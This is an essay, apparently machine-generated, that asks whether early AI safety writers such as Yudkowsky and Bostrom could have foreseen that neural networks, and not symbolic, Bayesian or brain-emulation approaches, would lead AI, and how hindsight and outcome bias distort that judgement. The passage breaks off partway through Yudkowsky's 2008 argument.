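# What Early AI Safety Thinkers Could Have Known About Which Paradigm Would Produce Advanced AI

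## The question and the candidate routes to general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Around the year 2000, when researchers had no agreed plan for building one, a small group of people began to argue that it might be dangerous. They had to guess what kind of machine it would be before they could say anything definite about the danger, because a program made of hand-written rules can go wrong in ways that a copy of a human brain would not, and a safeguard for one may not work for the other.

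By late 2026 the most capable AI systems are large neural networks, trained first to predict text. Much of the safety writing from 2000 to 2014 is about other kinds of machine. Whether that was a mistake depends on what people could have known at the time. The question is therefore whether a reasonable observer, meaning a hypothetical well-read person with only the public evidence available in, say, 2001 or 2008, should have put more weight on neural networks than the early safety thinkers did.

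### The people

Many of them first met on mailing lists. The Extropians list, a 1990s forum for technological optimists, included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Yudkowsky then started a splinter list, SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), to discuss the most extreme technologies. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates SL4's first email to 6 February 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one participant remembers a long argument there over whether AGI would be safe by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would not.

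In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that somebody would have to align such a system, that is, make its goals agree with humane values.

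The academic centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, that the institute at first had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a primary topic only around 2011, after the AI chapter of a book that Bostrom had begun in 2009 outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute was also involved in the group blog Overcoming Bias, which opened in November 2006 and from which the forum LessWrong grew. The circles overlapped a good deal. MIRI introduced Hanson as a research associate of FHI when it published Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

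Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, moved in the same circles as AI safety writers. Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, under Marcus Hutter (discussed below). According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, mainly to get one minute with its funder Peter Thiel. He also spoke at FHI's first conference on AI, in January 2011. Stanford HAI's *Demis Hassabis* describes DeepMind as drawing on neuroscience and developing general-purpose learning algorithms. A safety writer in 2011 could therefore easily have met people who were committing their careers to machines that learn.

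### Six routes

Symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), manipulates explicit symbols using rules that people write. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, describes a top-down method in which a programmer starts with a task, imagines processes that could perform it, and breaks those into parts simple enough to program. The best-known attempt to reach general intelligence this way is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and whose staff entered common-sense facts and rules into a database by hand. Minsky thought such programs were very good at systematic search and at managing subgoals. He thought they did badly in everyday situations with more exceptions than rules, which is why engineers could build a robot to assemble machinery in a factory but not one to help with housework.

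A Bayesian agent holds explicit probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, P(h | e) = P(e | h) P(h) / P(e), where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. It takes the action with the highest expected value. Pathfinder, a 1980s program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, worked roughly like this. Suppose a disease has a prior probability of 10%, and a feature visible under the microscope appears in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who do not. Seeing the feature raises the probability to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), about 31%. The program can then calculate whether a further test is worth its cost. But people had to supply the list of diseases and features, and a general agent would need to come up with its own hypotheses.

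AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, avoids this problem by considering every computable hypothesis at once and giving more weight to simpler ones. No computer can run AIXI, so any working system based on it has to approximate it. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports a London talk in which Legg presented one such approximation, MC-AIXI. It had learned noughts and crosses, paper-scissors-rock, mazes in which it could see only its immediate surroundings, and simple computer games such as Pac-Man, all without any built-in knowledge of how to play well. Its developers were moving on to draughts, with chess to follow.

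Whole brain emulation requires much less theory. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a computer. If the copy is good enough, it should think as the original did, even if nobody can explain how it does so. Sandberg and Bostrom published the concrete proposal, a roadmap, in 2008 after a workshop at FHI.

A neural network consists of simple connected units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal. Research on such networks is called connectionism. The network learns from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. For each example, the trainer measures the error L in the output and moves each weight w slightly in the direction that reduces it: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. Backpropagation computes all those derivatives in one pass backwards through the network.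 Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers, usually with backpropagation. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from American mail, and in 2012 a far larger network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Minsky, writing between those dates, granted that faster computers had made networks promising at pattern recognition. He thought they were far weaker at parsing, causal analysis and reasoning towards a goal, and blamed their lack of an adequate short-term memory.

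In evolved designs, a computer generates many candidate programs, keeps the better ones and breeds variants from them. Hybrid designs combine several methods, as Minsky recommended. He wanted a managing layer that would switch to another kind of representation whenever the current one got stuck. OpenCog, which the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel launched in 2008, fits both categories because it combines probabilistic logic with an evolutionary search for useful programs.

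The term "seed AI" can apply to more than one of these routes. It means a designed program that starts below human level and improves its own code, which describes how the program would grow but reveals little about what it consists of. The routes also overlap. Legg's talk covered MC-AIXI, deep belief networks (an early form of many-layered neural network) and the brain's system for learning from reward, so placing him under any single route would be misleading.

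### How specific was the forecast?

People who say that somebody "predicted deep learning" may mean any of four things, each of which includes the one before:

1. The system will mostly learn what it knows.
2. The learner will be a neural network.
3. Its makers will train it end to end, as one piece, at very large scale.
4. They will train it largely by having it predict text.

Minsky's essay illustrates the distance between these levels. He asks why we cannot let our machines "do experiments, or read some books, or go to school". Read generously, that expresses a hope for the first level and hints at the fourth. But he also calls purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", which goes against the second. Someone could therefore want a machine that reads books and still expect it to be quite unlike GPT.

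Because the levels nest, the probability of each is the probability of the previous level multiplied by the conditional probability of the added step. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer in 2005 gave 80% to the first level, 40% to neural networks if the system learns, 30% to huge end-to-end training if it is a network, and 20% to text prediction if all of that holds. The second level then gets 32%, the third just under 10%, and the fourth about 2%. None of the steps looks unreasonable, yet the fourth level is what happened. It was therefore fairly easy to predict that AI would learn, but predicting that it would be a large network trained on text would have been remarkable.

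There was even some reason to bet against the fourth level. In humans, language is a separate faculty. The science journalist Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics or play chess. An observer who knew this might have expected a text predictor to become a language module and little else. After models had turned out to do more than that, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, offered Musser an explanation. He said that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that nothing in these models cleanly separates language from reasoning.

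### Which route, when, and what to work on

On his closing slide in 2009, Legg predicted that by the early 2020s desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ operations a second), researchers would have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, and neuroscientists would understand the brain's reward learning fairly well. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and some would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster. He also predicted that there would be no practical theory of "Friendly AI", the name at the time for AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

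That makes three claims, about the route, the date and the state of safety research, and a person can be right about one and wrong about the others. Bostrom, as Sandberg notes, estimated in a 1997 paper that enough computing power for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Someone could accept those dates without having a view on what software would use the power. The questions are partly connected, though. Brain scanning needs decades of progress in instruments, so someone who expected AGI in 2080 had more reason to expect it to come from emulation than someone who expected it in 2025.

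Which route safety researchers should have worked on is a different question from which was most likely, because it also depends on how useful the work would be. Suppose a researcher in 2008 thinks neural networks are 50% likely to arrive first and explicit Bayesian agents 20%. A few years of work would lower the risk by five percentage points if Bayesian agents arrive first, but by only one point if networks do, since nobody yet knows what the networks will look like. The expected gain is then 1.0 point for work on Bayesian agents and 0.5 for work on networks, so the researcher should study the less likely route. The five-point estimate is open to doubt, but the example shows why a researcher's forecast can't be inferred from their choice of subject alone. MIRI's work on foundational mathematics from 2013 to 2018 is therefore only weak evidence about which kind of machine its staff expected.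 Establishing what they expected requires dated records of what they wrote about the route.

### What happened after 2014

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat one of the world's strongest Go players. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design well suited to training on very large amounts of text. OpenAI and others then trained ever larger transformers, called large language models (LLMs), to predict the next word. OpenAI's ChatGPT brought them to the general public at the end of 2022. Sandberg writes that the machine-learning advances of the 2010s surprised even insiders. If that is right, the safety thinkers were among many who did not foresee them.

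The leading systems in late 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra, released on 3 September, descend from these models. After training them to predict text, developers add a good deal of training by trial and error, and the models can use other software for tasks they do poorly, so they slightly resemble Minsky's hybrid. No system based mainly on hand-written logic, explicit Bayesian inference or a scanned brain competes with them across general tasks.

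### Will neural networks get there?

Whether these networks will reach AGI is still disputed, and part of the dispute is over what the term means. Musser reports that OpenAI believes AGI may have arrived with Astra or may be imminent. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses" in a data centre, for instance 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. Google DeepMind expects AI, "and ultimately" AGI, to drive one of the great transformations in history, but does not say when. Agüera y Arcas argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate.

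LeCun is the best-known dissenter. His position is awkward for the laboratories because he shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work on deep learning that their products rest on (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, and that he regards language models as a dead end. He repeated the point in Paris on 16 September 2026. A language model learns to continue a sequence of words, whereas his alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an internal representation of its surroundings and tries to predict how they will change, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He called Amodei's "country of geniuses" complete nonsense in a podcast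 interview quoted in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, and said that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI.

LeCun's main argument, set out for Chinese readers in Yang (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, compares the amount of data that models and children receive. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word) at about three bytes each. That is 60 to 90 terabytes, and it includes nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, receiving about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that text can never be enough. The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a crude measure. One moment of vision nearly repeats the last, whereas text is already condensed, and children blind from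 birth grow up with ordinary intelligence. The leading models now also train on images, so the argument applies less well to them than to a model trained only on text.

Others object on different grounds. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet and would learn much better from far less data. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that in March 2025, 76% of 475 AI researchers told the scientific society AAAI that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. That survey is ageing, since the researchers were judging the systems that existed a year and a half before Astra.

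An objection's bearing on the early forecasts depends on which of the four levels it concerns. JEPA is itself a neural network that learns from data, so if LeCun is right, the first two levels still hold but the fourth does not. Bach's objection also applies to the third, because a compact learner that needs little data would not need training on today's scale. Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to return to systems with hand-written knowledge. The early forecasts can therefore be judged at all four levels as predictions of what would lead the field in 2026, but only the first level is close to settled as a prediction of what will first reach AGI.

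## How knowing the outcome distorts judgement of an earlier bet

Anyone who judges these forecasts in 2026 already knows that large neural networks became the leading approach. Psychologists have found that such knowledge distorts judgement in at least two ways. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias makes a decision look better or worse depending on how it turned out, even when everyone agrees on the odds at the time.

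### Hindsight bias

The standard experiments date from 1975. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar episodes, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read only the description. Four other groups read the same text plus a final sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened, and in three of those groups the sentence was false. For the Gurkha campaign, students who took the test in English gave these average probabilities:

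| Ending | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

In all 24 comparisons of this kind across the episodes, students gave the reported ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False reports also raised their estimates, so the students can't simply have been remembering some history. Reading that an ending had happened roughly doubled the odds it seemed to have had beforehand, and the relative effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

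For example, the imaginary observer of 2005 gave neural networks a 32% chance, and doubling the odds would raise that to about 48%. If the laboratory result carries over, a reader today could look at the same evidence, think it justified roughly even odds, and conclude that the observer had been too sceptical.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the Gurkha passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who had read no ending rated it at 4.28. Hindsight can similarly change how important LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network seems. It now looks like an early sign of what was coming, but if a descendant of Cyc led the field today, historians might remember the network as a useful device for the post office.

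Fischhoff then told a new group of students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The average distortion was still 9.2 points, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. Another experiment is closer to judging early AI forecasts, because participants had to guess how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Participants who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

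People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

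A 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. At that size, roughly seven in ten people who know an outcome give it a higher probability than the average given by people who do not, which is about what Fischhoff found. The database records the other two attempts, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Because many other studies have found the bias, these failures cast more doubt on its exact size than on its direction.

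Warning people about hindsight bias does little. Asking them to "consider the opposite" by explaining how things could have gone differently seems to work better. In a 1988 study by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who had to write down a reason for each possible diagnosis were less biased than those who did not. The exercise reduces the bias but can't be relied on to eliminate it. For AI, it means writing down why a sensible person in 2005 might have expected logic, brain emulation or some hybrid to produce advanced AI, before judging how obvious it was that neural networks would.

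The claim that everyone should have seen deep learning coming is hindsight bias if it rests only on deep learning's eventual success and a few old papers which that success made famous. It could be a fair criticism if someone showed that the evidence available at the time favoured neural networks over other approaches.

It can be reasonable to learn from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four practically identical wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas win a fifth such war, the judge should raise their estimate for the next one above 50%. Similarly, the success of deep learning is good evidence about what neural networks can do, but it would be wrong to assume that somebody in 2005 had that evidence.

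### Outcome bias

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds, so that hindsight cannot distort their estimate of them. In the first of five studies, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

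Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by 0.70 points. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided this problem by giving each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. They found large differences, of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed a bias of 0.64 standard deviations, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). Some work on auditors suggests that making evaluators aware of the effect can counteract it.

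People make the same mistake about AI when they conclude that theory-first work was a bad bet because it failed. Theory-first work means trying to establish mathematically how a safe agent should reason before anyone knows how to build one, as MIRI did. The imaginary researcher of 2008 studied explicit Bayesian agents, the less likely route, because the expected benefit was greater. The researcher lost the bet when neural networks arrived first, but that didn't make the calculation behind it any better or worse. A critic needs to dispute the calculation itself, for example by arguing that people at the time had no reason to expect so much from a few years of theory.

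In their studies of gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people thought less of a decision when the option not chosen turned out well. Neural networks, the option that theory-first researchers did not choose, turned out very well. Theory-first work may therefore look more foolish today than it would if every route had stalled, though the reasoning behind it would have been the same.

Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision, as Baron and Hershey point out. If we don't know what information the decision-maker had, a bad result is some reason to suspect bad thinking. A long series of similar decisions can also show how often a kind of bet succeeds. Neither helps much in judging the early safety thinkers, because they left a large written record, so we have less need to infer their reasoning from the result, and we have only one history of AI development to learn from.

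### Excuses and lucky prophets

Fischhoff is right that occasional surprises are inevitable when information is limited, and that it is unfair to castigate people for them without admitting that the system is fallible. But someone overcorrecting for these biases could use his point to excuse any forecast. Sandberg remarks that the machine-learning advances of the 2010s surprised even insiders, which doesn't show that nobody could have done better. The insiders may have overlooked good evidence, and "surprised" covers both a person who had given deep learning a 20% chance and a person who had given it 1%.

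Forecasters in the Nixon study were overconfident, since too many of the events they had called extremely unlikely or impossible happened. That kind of miss should not be excused. Their faulty memories hid the overconfidence, because they recalled almost no case in which an event they thought unlikely had occurred. Calling every miss unforeseeable would hide it equally well.

A single miss rarely shows whether a forecaster was careless or unlucky, but several can. Suppose someone gives ten unrelated events a 5% chance each and four of them happen. If the 5% figures were right, the chance of four or more would be about one in a thousand.

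We can also give a forecaster undeserved credit when we notice him only because he was right. If 20 people in 2000 had each chosen one of the six routes by rolling a die, the chance that at least one picked neural networks would be 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97%, and on average about three would have. Each person who did could later produce a dated document naming the right route.

A correct prediction is still some evidence of insight. Suppose that one forecaster in ten has real insight and picks the right route half the time, while the rest guess at random among six routes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a forecaster who got it right has insight is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15) = 25%. That is well above the initial 10%, but three out of four forecasters who got it right were still just lucky. Baron and Hershey suggest that people may treat luck as a property of individuals, which would make them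 even more likely to give lucky forecasters too much credit, although the experiments did not test this idea directly.

Shane Legg's 2009 talk covered deep belief networks, MC-AIXI and the brain's reward learning. Quoting only his prediction about deep belief networks can make it look as if he foresaw the success of deep learning. He may well have had real insight, but to judge that, a reader has to look at everything he predicted, and at equally confident predictions about other routes by people whom nobody quotes any more.

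### Language models trained on old text

People can't forget an outcome on request, so some researchers have turned to language models. *Hindcast* (2026) describes the aim as measuring the probability a model would have given at a past date, before anyone knew the result. The easy method is to tell a modern model to use only what was known by that date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tried this with nine models and 470 resolved forecasting questions and found that it failed, much as it had with Fischhoff's students. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that a 52% gap remains between a model told to ignore its knowledge and one that lacks it.

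The more expensive method is to train a model only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training one with 13 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured surprise in bits per byte, −log₂(p)/n, where p is the probability the model assigns to a description and n is the description's length in bytes. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports answers from the model that treated a second world war as doubtful and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

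Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913 and measured its surprise at 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Its surprise also rose around the cutoff, whereas a modern model's stayed flat.

Both projects had trouble keeping later text out of their training data. The model built by Levine and colleagues learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that the archive had dated by its first issue. The bigger difficulty is interpreting a low probability. A model can assign a low probability to a description because the vocabulary is new, even if people of the time half expected the event. A better test would compare the description with equally modern-sounding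 descriptions of things that never happened.

Models whose training data ends in 1913 or 1930 can't provide useful evidence about deep learning, and neither team asked about it. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024. In principle, someone could give the 2008 model matched descriptions of a future led by neural networks and a future led by logic-based systems, and compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

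A poor forecast from such a model would prove little, because the largest has only 4 billion parameters and even strong models struggle with this kind of question. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that frontier models have trouble predicting scientific advances after their cutoff, although extra knowledge from before the cutoff consistently helped. *Hindcast* found that letting models look up older documents improved the forecasts of eight out of nine, but it helped only when those documents already discussed what later decided the event. For deep learning, that means looking for early discussion of large datasets, fast processors and ways to train networks with many layers.

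### Rules for judging an old forecast

The first rule is to rely on documents written before the outcome, because the Nixon study shows that even sincere recollections are unreliable. These documents can still mislead a modern reader, who will focus on the sentence about neural networks, so it is important to also read what the same author wrote about the other routes.

A second way to reduce this distortion is to compare each forecaster with contemporaries who had the same evidence. If most AI researchers in 2008 also gave neural networks little weight, the safety thinkers' mistake was not unusual. But both groups could have misread the evidence, so it needs to be checked directly as well.

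Misses have to be counted along with hits, for both famous and forgotten forecasters. Baron and Hershey remark that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. But successful forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as failed ones, including a check of whether the stated reasons were right.

A forecast should get credit only for the level of specificity it stated. Otherwise, comparing forecasts can mislead, as the Brier score shows. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Someone who gave an 80% chance that AI would mostly learn scores 0.04. Someone who gave neural networks a 40% chance scores 0.36, which looks much worse, but they were answering a harder question. If the first person gave networks only a 10% chance, they would score 0.81 on that same question. Most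 writers of the period gave no probabilities for the different routes, so a reader can often record only how specific their claims were and how confident they sounded.

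## What Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute wrote about the route to AI

Yudkowsky was the Singularity Institute's main author on AI design, and he wrote publicly about the subject from about age nineteen. He seldom put a probability on any route to AI, so readers have to infer his expectations from what he proposed to build and how he described the alternatives. Both changed a good deal between 1998 and 2008.

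### Programming thought by hand, 1998 to 2001

Yudkowsky's earliest clear statement on the route to AI is a message to the Extropians list of 14 September 1998. Another member had suggested copying the brain's neural networks, and expected memory, analogy and intuition to emerge from the artificial networks. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that both paradigms were "flat wrong". He wrote that thought "has to be programmed BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK". His model was Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for solving analogy puzzles, which reduces analogy to simpler elements such as bonds, groups and descriptions.

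Yudkowsky wanted a two-tier design in which a high-level mind that could cope with contradictions and missing information would direct fast, exact and stupid algorithms, much as a person uses a pocket calculator. Language models now use calculators in this way, but he did not anticipate how the upper tier would be built. He wanted programmers to write it, and he dismissed the idea that thought would materialise inside a neural network.

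Yudkowsky called this kind of machine a seed AI, and he assumed this method in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). In May 2000 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a guide to building a seed AI, with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* followed a year later and covered the goals and cognitive design that would make an AI benevolent.

The most concrete plan is in *Milestones for GISAI* ("General Intelligence and Seed AI"), a message to SL4 from August 2001. The programmers would first get the parts to work separately, then produce one "choreographed" thought whose symbols and structure they had chosen in advance. They would write the first symbols by hand, such as one for "three billiard balls", and work up to "number". Then they would delete "three" and place the AI in a simulated world where it had good reason to form the concept for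 itself. Yudkowsky guessed that the programmers could teach the system noughts and crosses about halfway through. Rules for improving rules would run in the background, as in Eurisko, a program Lenat wrote before Cyc. The work would begin to look "more like teaching and less like programming" only after the AI had rewritten itself in machine code.

In February 2002, in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky put the effort of building a seed AI at 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness. Programmers still had to do the hard part, designing most of a mind, before the seed AI could improve itself, so the plan committed him to a position on architecture.

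### The theory of 2002

The fullest account of that mind is a long chapter that Yudkowsky described, in *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, as the institute's attempt at a general theory of intelligence. It is therefore the best evidence of which approach to AI the institute as a whole expected to succeed.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a 2002 chapter by Yudkowsky, divides a mind into five layers. From the bottom up, they are code (the counterpart of neurons), sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts built out of concepts, and deliberation, or sequences of thoughts that solve problems. Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to write a high-level process directly, without the layers beneath it. He compares this to engineers who do not know how a processor adds two 32-bit numbers, so they try to store every sum as a separate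 fact. They would need about 18 billion billion entries (2⁶⁴), and would presumably regard this as a "common-sense problem" for addition. He thought systems like Cyc made the same mistake.

The second mistake he listed was confusing what can be built in with what must be learned. Evolution gave us circuits for vision but no knowledge of butterflies, he argued, and a butterfly concept written by hand will lack the richness of one abstracted from experience. If programmers had to supply a few concepts at the start, he wanted the AI to replace them with its own as early as possible. This was very different from his position in 1998. But he still expected programmers to write the sensory modalities, and deep learning later departed from his scheme on this point. LeCun's 1989 digit-reading network had already learned its own low-level visual features from examples.

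Yudkowsky is dismissive of neural networks but precise about them. He classes them with search trees and semantic nets as tools that work alone and need no store of existing complexity, and he says they are "generically" intelligent without being "generally" intelligent. One can train them on "any problem that has a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", where a shallow gradient means roughly that small changes produce small, informative differences in performance. He also grants that networks are easier to train than ordinary programs, because flipping one bit usually crashes a program but barely disturbs a network. He rejects "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain all of intelligence. He also thinks that people who boasted that early networks had the brain's parallel architecture should have compared them with an earthworm's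 brain at most.

If the phrase "relative to available computing power" is right, networks should be able to learn a wider range of problems as computers get faster. A forecaster could have asked how much wider, and that question deserved more attention. Yudkowsky did not pursue it, and in 2021 he wrote an essay against predicting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains.

By July 2006 he had dropped part of the theory. In *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, posted on SL4, he told the researcher Eric Baum that the chapter still seemed a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but that he no longer called intelligence "complex" unless he could say how. When he did not understand something, he now just said so. In his 2008 post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he again described the chapter as being about human intelligence, and said that when he wrote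 it he had thought he was writing about AI.

The 2006 change matters because "complexity" had been a large part of Yudkowsky's case against single-method approaches. If he no longer knew that intelligence needed many specialised subsystems, he had less reason to rule out a simple learning method applied on a large scale. In the same message he denied Baum's claim that finding the software of intelligence is computationally intractable. He argued that evolution had found better and better approximations by local search, each starting from the last, which could not have happened if improvements were impossibly rare. Gradient descent is also a local search, but Yudkowsky used the argument to defend recursive self-improvement and did not apply it to neural networks.

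### Smiles, tanks and chess, August 2008

By 2008 Yudkowsky was writing almost daily on the blog Overcoming Bias. His post "Magical Categories" criticises a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky worried that such a machine, once powerful, might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

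His main argument is that examples do little to determine which rule a program learns. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images and 2^(2^65536) ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Any realistic set of labelled photographs fits an enormous number of those sortings. Which one the program learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. He illustrates this with a story, which he says may or may not be true, about a network the US Army wanted to use to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 unseen photographs perfectly but failed the Pentagon's own tests, because every tank in the original set had been photographed under cloud.

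This is an argument about safety, and one of its premises is that a machine with learned values might become superintelligent. The counting shows that a learner needs a suitable bias, but only experiments could settle whether neural networks have one.

In one aside, Yudkowsky calls a neural network "a magical category-absorber" and sarcastically asks why one shouldn't make a chess player by running it over winning and losing sequences of moves. He says people in the 1950s thought AI might be that simple, and that this "turned out not to be the case". In 2016 DeepMind reported something close to this for Go, a harder game for computers. AlphaGo's move-choosing network learned first from expert games and then from wins and losses against versions of itself. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a search program ranked as a 2-dan amateur. The full AlphaGo still relied on search,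 so the aside is not completely wrong. Nobody had DeepMind's result in 2008, but the sarcasm was overconfident even then, because a network called TD-Gammon had learned to play excellent backgammon by self-play in the early 1990s.

Hibbard had a different objection to a chapter on AI risk that Yudkowsky published the same year. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he complains that Yudkowsky confuses reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with feed-forward neural networks, a specific algorithm. If Hibbard is right, some of Yudkowsky's doubts about training an AI by reward rested on his view of one kind of network.

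### The argument of November 2008

"Logical or Connectionist AI?", published on 17 November 2008, is the most quoted text in this dispute. It appeared during Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate that autumn over how suddenly AI would advance. Yudkowsky begins with the history of neural networks. The perceptron of 1957 could only separate examples that lie on either side of a flat boundary. Adding layers does not help if each layer is linear, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Nobody knew how to adjust the weights in nonlinear layers until backpropagation solved the problem in 1974, by his dating. He was astonished that something so simple in retrospect had taken seventeen years, and concluded that theory takes a long time and that work on Friendly AI had to start early.

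The argument then runs as follows, with the last step drawn from other posts of that year:

1. Enthusiasts say that logical AI has failed for decades, so intelligence is not logical, so we need neural networks.
2. The same pattern would support anything. All previous AIs failed, and none had lemon glazing, so the next one should have lemon glazing.
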